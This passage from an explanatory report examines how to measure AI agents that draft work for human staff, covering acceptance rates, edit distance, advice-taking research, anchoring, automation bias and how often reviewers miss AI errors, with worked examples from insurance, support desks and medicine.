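| A better answer | Disagreement | Acceptance |
| A worse answer | Disagreement | Acceptance |

The organisation can use a silent run to tell the first row from the rest, but it can't tell any of the rows apart with a visible run. To distinguish the last three, it needs an audit or a blind rating of both answers.

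### Acceptance rate and edit distance

If the agent's permanent job will be to write drafts, the acceptance rate is useful because it helps show whether workers will use them. It also helps to find the agent's weaknesses. At T-Tech, for example, workers accepted most of the clicks it suggested but only half of the messages. The acceptance rate doesn't measure accuracy, though, and can be higher or lower than it.

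Workers reject good suggestions. Borovkov and colleagues analysed 9,370 rejections from four days of copilot mode and estimated that 37.2% of the rejected suggestions had been acceptable. Workers had turned them down because, for example, they wanted a softer tone or decided to make an optional check first. If workers accepted 80% of suggestions and 37.2% of the rest were also acceptable, about 87% of all suggestions would be sound, provided every accepted one was. Workers also miss errors in drafts, which would lower that figure.

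The acceptance rate also depends on which drafts the organisation counts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and reports that, in live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited them before sending. If workers receive 1,000 drafts, open 200 and send 150 unchanged, they have accepted 75% of the drafts they opened but only 15% of those they received.

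Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the text the worker sent. Evaluators count it in characters or words and often divide it by the length of the text. The result depends on which version's length they use. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a measure that divides by the length of the final note, so a doctor who cuts a 300-word draft to 100 words gets a score of 200%, because the 200 deleted words are divided by the 100 that remain.

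Edit distance roughly measures how much typing a draft leaves for the worker, but not how serious its mistakes were. Changing "1 week" to "2 weeks" takes only two character edits, even though it doubles the patient's wait. Deleting a polite opening sentence may take 60 without changing the meaning. Edit distance also doesn't show the direction of a change. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation (2026)* compared drafts with final notes and found that, where clinicians replaced text, they added hedges such as "possible" more often than they removed them. This suggests that the drafts were too confident, but the edit distance would be the same if clinicians had removed hedges instead.

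The figure also depends on who edits the drafts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation (2026)* sorted 207 clinicians by how much they changed the vocabulary of their drafts. Most were moderate editors, but 28 removed about eight times as many everyday terms as the moderate group, and four left their drafts almost untouched. If a heavy editor joins a trial halfway through, the organisation could easily mistake the extra edits for a decline in the agent's performance.

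Even as a measure of effort, edit distance leaves out the time spent reading. The eye doctors averaged 28 seconds per answer when they could edit a draft, compared with 52 seconds when they wrote from scratch. When they changed the draft, they averaged 50 seconds, so they saved almost no time.

Neither figure shows what a worker failed to think of after reading the draft. *Dartmouth's AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, an article about the study by Seegmiller and colleagues, describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet, whereas a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A physician who had read the diet advice first might have sent it unchanged, and the run would have recorded an accepted draft with an edit distance of zero.

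## How far a suggestion moves a person's own answer

Some workers who accept a draft would have written much the same thing without it. To judge how much weight an accepted draft deserves as evidence, an organisation needs to know how often the draft changed the worker's answer, and by how much. Psychologists studied this question long before AI agents existed, mostly by asking people to estimate numbers.

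### The advice-taking experiment

In the standard experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees somebody else's, and then estimates again. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students 15 questions about historical dates, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. After answering them all, the students went through the questions again, this time seeing their first answer beside an "advisor's" answer, which the computer picked at random from 50 answers other people had given earlier. The students could keep or change their answer, and they earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

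Researchers usually report the result as the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance between the advice and the first estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a support worker thinks a customer should get a refund of $100. The agent suggests $150, and the worker settles on $115. The worker has moved $15 out of a possible $50, so the weight of advice is 15/50, or 0.3. The weight would be 0 if the worker ignored the suggestion and 1 if the worker adopted it.

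The mean weight in Yaniv's experiment was 0.27. At that weight, a student who first dated the canal's opening to 1905 and then saw an advisor's guess of 1830 would have changed the answer to about 1885. The correct date was 1869. The students would have done slightly better to move further, since Yaniv calculated from the correct answers that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. Even so, the advice cut their average error from 56 years to 45.

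The weights varied widely around the mean. Students moved little or not at all toward the suggestion in 58% of the answers (a weight of about 0.3 or less), and most or all of the way in 22% (about 0.7 or more). The large moves matter most in a visible run, because they can turn a disagreement between worker and agent into a match.

### Where the measure breaks down

The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula divides by zero. If an agent suggests $100 to a worker who already has $100 in mind, the figure doesn't change, but the worker may become surer of it and less inclined to check. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* criticises research on advice for concentrating on people's best guesses, when advice can also change how likely they think other answers are.

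The measure is also erratic when the worker's first answer and the agent's suggestion are close. If the worker first answers $100, the agent suggests $102, and the worker decides on $105 after another look at the order, the weight is 2.5. A worker who moves away from the suggestion gets a negative weight. Weights above 1 or below 0 are rare in the laboratory. Yaniv's students ended up between their first answer and the advice, or on one of the two, more than 95% of the time. Some researchers count any weight above 1 as 1 and any weight below 0 as 0.

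Many decisions in a shadow run are choices, such as "approve" or "deny", rather than numbers. On a yes-or-no question, the worker either keeps their own answer or switches to the agent's, so the weight for a single case is either 0 or 1. The average weight over the cases where the worker at first disagreed with the agent is the switch rate, which is the share of those cases in which the worker adopts the agent's answer.

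### How much people discount advice

People generally give advice less weight than their own opinion. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting. Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own answer but can't see the advisor's reasons.

If that is right, people who know more should discount advice more, and they did. The more accurate half of Yaniv's students gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half. A second experiment, with 48 people, varied how far the advice was from the first answer. The more accurate half gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice only 0.17, perhaps because they could tell that a very different date was implausible. The less accurate half moved about halfway toward the advice, whatever the distance.

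*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their answers 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. An organisation can therefore affect the results of a visible run by how it introduces the agent. If a manager tells one team that the agent did brilliantly in testing and tells another team nothing, the first team will probably follow the same drafts more often than the second.

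### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

Those averages come mainly from experiments on advice in general, and people may treat software's advice differently from a colleague's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested this by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its stated source. The advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm.

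| Task | Participants | Weight if labelled as an algorithm's | Weight if labelled as other people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In the photograph task, people's confidence in their answer also rose by about nine points out of 100 after advice from "an algorithm", twice the rise after advice from other people. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers wrongly expected people to prefer human advice.

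Seventy US national security professionals, who made forecasts as part of their jobs, gave little weight to advice from either source. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who were told the same advice came from an algorithm. Experienced claims assessors might likewise keep to their own answers more than new recruits would.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found what looks like the opposite. In one of their five studies, 361 people predicted how well MBA students had done, using data from the students' applications. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of a statistical model's predictions next to the students' real results. Others saw how accurate their own predictions had been, or both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own. People who had seen the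 model's predictions and the real results were less likely to choose the model, even if they had seen it predict more accurately than they did.

The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants were also willing to use the model before they saw it err. The experiments also measured different things. Dietvorst's participants had to use the model for all their predictions or none, whereas Logg's measure, the weight of advice, can show a partial move toward the advice.

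In a visible run, workers' response to the agent may change even if the agent doesn't. A team that trusts the drafts at first may become warier after catching a few bad ones, and a manager could mistake the lower acceptance rate for a decline in the agent. Trust may be slow to recover, since Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. But workers can edit the drafts, which may make them more forgiving. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly.

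Not everyone prefers algorithms to begin with. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates judging advice from deciding whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions. Consumers choosing for themselves may behave differently from staff who handle their employer's tickets all day, but the result conflicts with Logg's, so an organisation can't assume its workers will lean either way.

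### Is it anchoring?

People who write about AI suggestions often use the term "anchoring" for the way a suggestion pulls a person's answer toward it. In the classic demonstration, published in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage themselves. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

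A difference of 55 points on the wheel moved the estimates by 20 points, or 36% of the distance, even though people had every reason to think the wheel was random. People in the meta-analysis moved about as far towards advice from an adviser with a neutral description. The comparison is rough because Tversky and Kahneman's participants gave no first estimate.

An agent's suggestion differs from an arbitrary anchor because it usually carries some information. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) argues that the term "anchoring bias" is therefore misleading. Collins's main example is a 2022 paper by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. In one experiment, some workers saw an AI's predictions and others worked alone. The researchers said the AI was 85% accurate, and its accuracy matched this on the practice questions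 but was only about 60% on the main task. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its predictions did worse than people who worked alone. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence of anchoring bias.

Collins replies that it is reasonable to rely on a source that seems to be right 85% of the time. People could have avoided doing worse when the AI was wrong only by ignoring it completely, and then they would have lost its help the rest of the time. People who saw its predictions did much better when it was right, so overall accuracy was about the same with and without the AI.

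A small calculation supports Collins. Suppose a worker is 60% sure that a claim should be approved, and an agent recommends denial. The agent is right on 80% of such claims, and its errors are unrelated to the worker's. The chance that the worker is right and the agent wrong is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. The chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. When they disagree, the agent is right with probability 0.32/0.44, or about 73%, so the worker should switch, and it would be a mistake to call that a bias.

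Collins argues that people more often change their answers too little in response to a suggestion than too much. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Collins also reanalysed data from the research on modifiable algorithms. Among participants who chose to use the model, one group's changes to the model's forecasts increased the error, while another group's changes had no effect on it.

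Comparing an agent with its workers in a shadow run requires the answers the workers would have given alone. Taking the agent's advice hides those answers just as thoroughly when it is sensible as when it is biased. In Yaniv's third experiment, a computer made up advice for 76 people by adding a fixed number of years to their first answer or subtracting it, so that half the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. The participants couldn't see the pattern, so they had no reason to treat the advice as worthless. They gave it an average weight of between 0.23 and 0.38, depending on their knowledge and on how far the advice was from their first answer. Their answers moved closer to the computer's, but their accuracy hardly changed.

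In the refund example, two workers would each have paid $100 if they had worked alone, but the agent suggests $150. One worker looks up the policy, finds that $150 is correct and changes the figure. The other clicks "accept" without looking. In both cases, the record shows a match with the agent and leaves out the worker's own answer of $100. If the policy had said $100, the first worker would have kept that figure, while the second would have overpaid the customer by $50. Following software without checking it is a form of automation bias, and it lowers the quality of the work whenever the agent is wrong. But any change a worker makes because of the agent contaminates the comparison, even if the worker checked the policy first.

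The word "anchoring" is best used only when a suggestion moves a person's answer further than the information in it justifies. An organisation that finds its workers' answers moving towards the agent's has found contamination, but it needs audited answers to tell whether any of the movement was a mistake.

### From the laboratory to the support desk

A company can't use a laboratory weight of 0.3 or 0.4 to predict how far its own workers will move. Most obviously, workers in a visible run, unlike laboratory participants, rarely write down a first answer. The draft is already there when they open the ticket, and they may never decide what they would have said without it.

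People might follow advice much more closely if they haven't first committed to an answer. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested a similar idea by asking students to estimate the calories in various foods with the help of other people's estimates. In the first experiment, one group knew the name of the food and made their own estimate before seeing five others. They kept their original figure 52.5% of the time. A second group saw six estimates for a food identified only by a letter, so they had no basis for their own opinion. This group weighed the estimates more evenly and was more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories compared with 76.

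In the next experiment, the researchers showed the first group six estimates without first asking for their own. The average errors were again 76 and 66. Students who knew the food still gave answers further from the average of the advice than those who didn't, which suggests that they formed a private opinion without being asked and favoured advice close to it.

A worker who reads the customer's message before the draft may therefore form a view and keep it, even though nobody has recorded it. A worker who reads the draft first is more like the students with the unnamed food, at least until they reach the message. If so, two companies could get different results from the same agent because one puts the draft above the message and the other below.

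In these experiments, typing a new number takes no more work than repeating the old one, but a support worker can send a draft in seconds or spend several minutes writing a reply. This difference in effort probably makes workers follow drafts more than the laboratory figures suggest. The eye doctors who answered questions about cataract surgery, for example, left most of their drafts unchanged. On the other hand, workers know their own cases well and must answer for mistakes, which should make them follow drafts less than the students and online volunteers in most of the experiments, who were guessing. The laboratory evidence shows that suggestions move people's answers, but it can't be used to calculate a correction for a particular visible run.

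### Measuring influence apart from agreement

Studies of professionals making yes-or-no judgements are more like a visible run. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed four studies in which clinicians looked at a medical image or recording, gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The paper reports more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians, though the four groups it describes add up to 314.

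Campagner and colleagues argue that researchers often treat agreement with an AI as reliance on it. A clinician whose final answer matches the AI's may already have had that answer before seeing the AI's. Their influence index therefore compares agreement before and after the clinician sees the AI's answer, and adjusts for matches expected by chance. A score of zero means agreement didn't change.

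| Study | Clinicians | Final agreement with the AI | Influence index | Approximate switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 0.00 | 10% |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 0.13 | 28% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 0.18 | 32% |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 72% | 0.27 | 45% |

The MRI and X-ray studies ended with almost the same level of agreement, but the AI hardly changed the radiologists' answers and changed the orthopaedic specialists' answers a great deal. The final answers alone could not have shown this difference.

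The switch rates in the last column are a rough calculation from the paper's rounded figures, treating each question as having two possible answers. In the X-ray study, clinicians changed their answer in 24% of cases. They moved to the AI's answer in 19%, so they moved away from it in the other 5%. They agreed with the AI in 72% of cases after seeing its answers, so they must have agreed in 58% beforehand (72 − 19 + 5) and disagreed in 42%. They therefore switched to the AI's answer in 19 of those 42, or 45%. The same numbers can be used to calculate the index. If the two answers are equally common, chance produces 50% agreement. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, 58% becomes 0.16 and 72% becomes 0.44, a difference of 0.28, which is close to the paper's 0.27.

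As in the laboratory, people who knew less changed their answers more. In the ECG study, novices who received a plain diagnosis from the AI changed their answer in about a quarter of cases, always to match the AI's diagnosis. Experts did so in fewer than a tenth of cases.

The individual figures need caution. The X-ray result rests on seven people and 12 images. The MRI figure of zero is odd because the paper's own breakdown by specialisation and type of AI support gives every group of radiologists a positive index, from 0.04 to 0.15. In three of the four studies, the researchers simulated the AI at an accuracy they had set in advance, and the clinicians filled in an online questionnaire about old cases. In the endoscopy study, clinicians watched each clip a second time with the AI's markings on it, so some may have changed their minds because they had looked again rather than because of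 the AI.

Campagner and colleagues propose another measure, appropriate influence, to show whether clinicians follow the AI when they should. Clinicians get credit for adopting correct advice and for rejecting wrong advice. When they already agree with the AI on the right diagnosis, they get credit only if they become more confident. The score is adjusted so that 0 matches chance and 1 is perfect. It was −0.05 across all four studies and −0.59 for the MRI scans. These figures are less alarming than they look, because a radiologist who is right, agrees with the AI and is already completely sure gets no credit, as her confidence can't rise. The influence index is easier to interpret and is enough for detecting contamination.

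Using the index in a visible run would require workers to record an answer before they see the draft. The agent may influence even that answer. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, asked people to estimate distances between European capitals and found that advice on some distances improved their first estimates of other distances, particularly if the advice was good. A worker who has read 50 of the agent's drafts may approach the next ticket differently even before seeing the draft for it.

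## How often workers pass on an agent's mistakes

In a visible run, the worker is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes before they reach a customer. A mistake the worker misses harms the customer and also counts as a match, which makes the agent look better than it is.

### Commission and omission

The term "automation bias" comes from research on pilots. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, used it for the errors people make when they rely on a machine's cues instead of looking and thinking for themselves. A commission error is following a wrong output. For example, an agent drafts a letter denying a claim under an exclusion that isn't in the policy, and the assessor sends it. An omission error is missing something because the machine didn't flag it. For example, an agent that screens invoices might overlook two with the same number, and the assessor, seeing no warning,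 pays both.

The best-known result comes from *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), which tested automated checklists during an engine fire in a flight simulator. The checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of pilots complied, whereas only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. The automation can therefore account for only about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

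In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who had only the instruments.

Jovchevski and colleagues count following a wrong output as automation bias only if the person could have found evidence against it. In the weak form, people never look at that evidence. In the strong form, they see it and follow the machine anyway. An assessor who doesn't open the policy shows the weak form. One who reads the policy, doesn't find the exclusion the agent cited, and decides that the agent must know better shows the strong form. The customer gets the same wrong letter in both cases, but putting the policy next to the draft might help only the first assessor.

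### How many mistakes get through

The experiment closest to a visible run on a support desk is by Biro and colleagues (2025). In a simulation, they asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

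For each error, at least 65% of the physicians missed it, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, adds that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one physician dealt with all four faulty drafts.

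At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, but at most nine sent any one faulty draft unedited. So for every faulty draft, at least four physicians changed something and left the error in. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always edited AI drafts before sending them, but this doesn't mean they caught the mistakes. An organisation that counts every edited draft as checked will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

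Asking the workers is not enough either. Of the 20 physicians, 15 agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 19 had sent at least one with an error in it, so at least 14 of the 15 who agreed had sent an error.

These percentages are rough because they come from 20 physicians and four errors. Physicians also miss conditions like the blood clot and the ketoacidosis without AI, and the experiment can't show how many would have missed them without a draft because every physician worked from drafts. The outdated vaccine advice is easier to attribute to the draft, at least for physicians who knew the current guidance.

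*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, March 2026) did collect unaided answers. In the study, 28 pathology professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with an AI's figure on the screen. In each round, they had only 10 seconds per image for half the images. The figures came from a real AI, which was very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest.

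To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common type of DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants switched to the AI's side of this threshold. They corrected a wrong answer in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right one in the other 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38/560), similar to the 6–11% in earlier medical studies.

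That 7% isn't directly comparable with the two-thirds in the message experiment, because the two figures have different denominators. The 560 estimates include all those for which the AI was right and there was no mistake to follow, so the chance that a pathologist who was right would give in to a wrong suggestion must be higher than 7%. As a share of all 18 drafts, the physicians' misses come to about 15%. Even this isn't a fair comparison, because the 15% includes errors the physicians might have made without help, while the 7% covers only correct answers that the pathologists later abandoned.

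Some of those 38 reversals might have happened without the AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary a lot between observers, and a person who says 24% one day may well say 27% two weeks later. Nobody in the experiment repeated the task without the AI, so we don't know how many estimates would have crossed the threshold anyway.

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring separately, by calculating how much the final estimates depended on the AI's figure (a weight of 0.44) and on the participant's own earlier estimate (0.55). With these weights, a participant who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%. If 20% was correct, this counts as automation bias because the participant has crossed the 25% line. A participant who first estimated 60% and then saw 90% would move further, to about 73%, but would not count because both estimates are above the line. The 7%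 therefore leaves out most of the AI's influence.

Much of that influence may have been sensible. Rosbach and colleagues cite the view that a weight of about half is reasonable for good independent advice, and the AI reduced the average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time limit. Participants also moved towards the AI's figure when it was worse than their own, though less far, and they often had no way of knowing that it was worse.

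The 10-second limit did not make reversals more common, as there were 19 with it and 19 without it. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the limit, compared with 19 without it, and the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48. With only 19 cases in each group, the larger errors could be due to chance. A support desk whose workers are often in a hurry still has reason to take them seriously.

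### What makes a mistake easier to miss

Some mistakes are much harder to spot than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI". The researchers had written these figures themselves. People caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or year. When spotting the mistake required them to apply the definitions they had been given, they caught only 31%.

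Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half the participants could mark a figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the correct one. Those who had to enter a figure challenged fewer suggestions, which Beck and colleagues describe as reduced engagement. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others).

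Most visible runs have the same imbalance built in, so part of any acceptance rate may measure how tedious it is to say no.

Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%, but the offer had no consistent effect on accuracy. This is weak evidence against incentives in general, since the bonus was small and most people could expect to miss it. Attitudes to AI made more difference. Among participants who had answered an earlier survey, those who liked AI and automation let more wrong figures through than the sceptics did.

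No group worked without suggestions, so Beck and colleagues can't say how many of the missed mistakes were due to automation bias. Some of the tables were hard, and in one case only 21% of people recognised that the suggested figure was correct.

The direction of a mistake can also affect how closely people check it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed score of 5 out of 10. Each of the five answers was labelled correct or incorrect, so the teachers could easily work out that the score was wrong. The right score was 8 for some teachers, which made the proposal too harsh, and 2 for the rest, which made it too lenient. Goulas et al. also randomly attributed the proposed score to a colleague or an AI, then asked the teachers for their own score.

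| Proposed score | Average distance from the right score, "colleague" | Average distance from the right score, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who left the score alone would have been three points off, so on average the teachers corrected only part of the error. The label made a difference only when the score was too harsh. The simple averages in that row differ by about 14%, and Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds. The difference in the lenient row could easily be chance.

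This experiment tested the effect of the AI label. It can't show the effect of the suggested score itself, because every teacher saw one. Each teacher also graded only one invented exercise, in return for a €0.50 donation to charity. If the result carries over to insurance, an agent's unjustified denial would get less scrutiny than the same denial from a colleague. Nobody has shown that it does, but an insurer running a visible trial could easily count wrongful denials and wrongful approvals separately.

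Agents often attach their reasoning to a draft, which can make mistakes harder to catch. *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses with AI advice. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, explanations would raise overall accuracy by about 2.5 points, but the students would follow more of its mistakes than they would without explanations.

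Experience does not reliably stop workers from passing on an AI's mistakes. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study of mammograms in which wrong advice made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience, and a study of pilots in which the experienced ones made more omission errors than the inexperienced. In Greece, the AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. A company that picks its most senior or most enthusiastic workers for a visible run cannot assume that they will catch more mistakes than anyone else.

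### What a draft leaves out

A draft can also make a reply worse by leaving something out, as with the diet advice that never raised the possibility of pregnancy. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, studied how drafts affect the content of replies. The language model GPT-4 wrote 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and an oncologist edited them for realism. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's replies until the drafts were fit to send.

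The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited versions 160, so editing shortened the drafts very little. The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the oncologists' own replies. Compared with those replies, the drafts offered more education, more advice on self-care and more on what to do if things got worse. They were less likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to say what the doctor would do next. An earlier version of the paper, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (2023), reports that the assisted replies also contained fewer clinical actions than the manual ones.

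Recommending fewer actions isn't necessarily worse care, since some of the appointments the oncologists suggested when working alone may have been unnecessary. But in 11 of 156 assessments, the oncologists judged that an unedited draft risked severe harm, and in one that it risked death, mostly because the draft misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. This kind of omission error is easy to overlook because a draft that leaves out the urgency can still read as a fluent, complete reply.

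The study can't fully separate the effect of the drafts from the effect of order, because all six oncologists worked manually first and with drafts second. By the second stage they had had practice and may have been tired or bored. Order alone can hardly explain why replies grew almost fivefold and took on the drafts' content, but it might explain part of the fall in clinical actions. Giving half the doctors the drafts first would have separated the two effects.

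The oncologists also didn't know who had written the drafts. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, they mistook GPT-4's text for a human's in 31% of cases, so in those cases they can't have been deferring to a machine. A colleague's draft might have changed their replies in much the same way, which suggests that teaching workers to distrust AI won't solve the problem on its own.

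### When mistakes become rare

As agents improve, workers will see fewer mistakes, and they may get worse at catching the ones that remain. This worry is older than AI agents. A Flight Safety Foundation bulletin (1989) pointed out that highly reliable cockpit computers leave pilots watching for faults that almost never occur. It called this "a classic vigilance task", meaning a long, uneventful watch of the sort people do badly.

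Biro and colleagues similarly suggest that their physicians may have missed mistakes because most of the drafts were fine and they stopped looking closely. They did not test this, and four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, so mistakes were not rare. If anything, the result shows that people can miss most mistakes even when mistakes are common.

Better evidence comes from an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), where participants put in less effort when the AI was confident in its prediction. An agent that improves will presumably be confident more often, so its users would check less. But participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own judgement. That tendency makes people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but it also means they miss some good ones.

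Beck and colleagues, however, found no sign that a good start makes people careless. Half of their participants saw three correct figures first and half saw three wrong ones, and the two groups did about equally well on the next seven. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work by Nourani and colleagues (2021), in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Their own experiment tested whether first impressions last, but it was short, and four of the last seven figures were wrong for both groups, so the overall error rates were 40% and 70%. The result may not apply to a worker who has read 200 good drafts in a row.

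None of these experiments kept the task the same and varied only the share of wrong suggestions, say 20% for one group and 2% for another, so the effect of rarity on people who check an agent's drafts is unknown. People may also miss a larger share of a better agent's mistakes because of the kind of mistakes it still makes. If an agent stops mistyping numbers before it stops misapplying rules, the remaining mistakes will be the kind that Beck's participants caught only 31% of the time.

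Suppose that workers miss a larger share of the agent's mistakes as the agent improves, and that they reject only drafts that are wrong. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 drafts.

| | Weaker agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 200 | 20 |
| Share of wrong drafts that workers miss | 50% | 80% |
| Wrong drafts sent to customers | 100 | 16 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 100 | 4 |

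Customers are much better off with the better agent, even though its mistakes get past workers more easily. Even if workers stopped checking altogether, 20 wrong replies would go out, far fewer than 100. Workers' tendency to miss rarer mistakes could therefore cancel out the benefit of a better agent only if the remaining mistakes were much more serious.

The effect on measurement is worse. The better agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, but workers reject only one twenty-fifth as many of its drafts. A manager who treats rejections as a count of mistakes would estimate the better agent's error rate at 0.4% instead of the true 2%, and the weaker agent's at 10% instead of 20%. As the agent improves, the estimate becomes a smaller fraction of the true rate. A company therefore shouldn't assume that the share of mistakes its workers miss in an early trial will be the same two versions later.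 It can measure the share again by planting known errors among the drafts.

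## How much showing the drafts raises measured agreement

How much a visible run raises the agreement rate depends on how often workers would have disagreed with the agent and how often its drafts change their minds.

### From switching to agreement

Call the agreement rate in a silent run *A*. Worker and agent disagree in the remaining share of cases, 1 − *A*. Suppose that workers who see the drafts switch to the agent's answer in a share *s* of those cases, and never abandon an answer that they already shared with the agent. Then:

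visible agreement = *A* + *s*(1 − *A*)

In the earlier insurance example, unassisted workers agreed with the agent on 760 of 1,000 claims. On the other 240, the agent was wrong 160 times and right 80 times. Suppose the insurer had shown them the agent's answers, and the workers had adopted 40 of the 160 wrong ones and 48 of the 80 right ones. They would have switched on 88 of the 240 claims, a switch rate of about 37%, and agreement would have risen from 76% to 84.8%.

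These workers show some judgement, since they adopt 60% of the agent's right answers and only 25% of its wrong ones. The agent gives the same answers in both runs, so its accuracy is 80% in each.

| | Silent run | Visible run |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 76% | 84.8% |
| Agent's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agent's errors that appear as disagreements | 160 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Matches in which both are wrong | 40 of 760 | 80 of 848 |

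The visible run exposes fewer of the agent's mistakes. An insurer that audited only the disagreements and assumed every match was correct would estimate the agent's accuracy at 88% after the visible run and 84% after the silent one.

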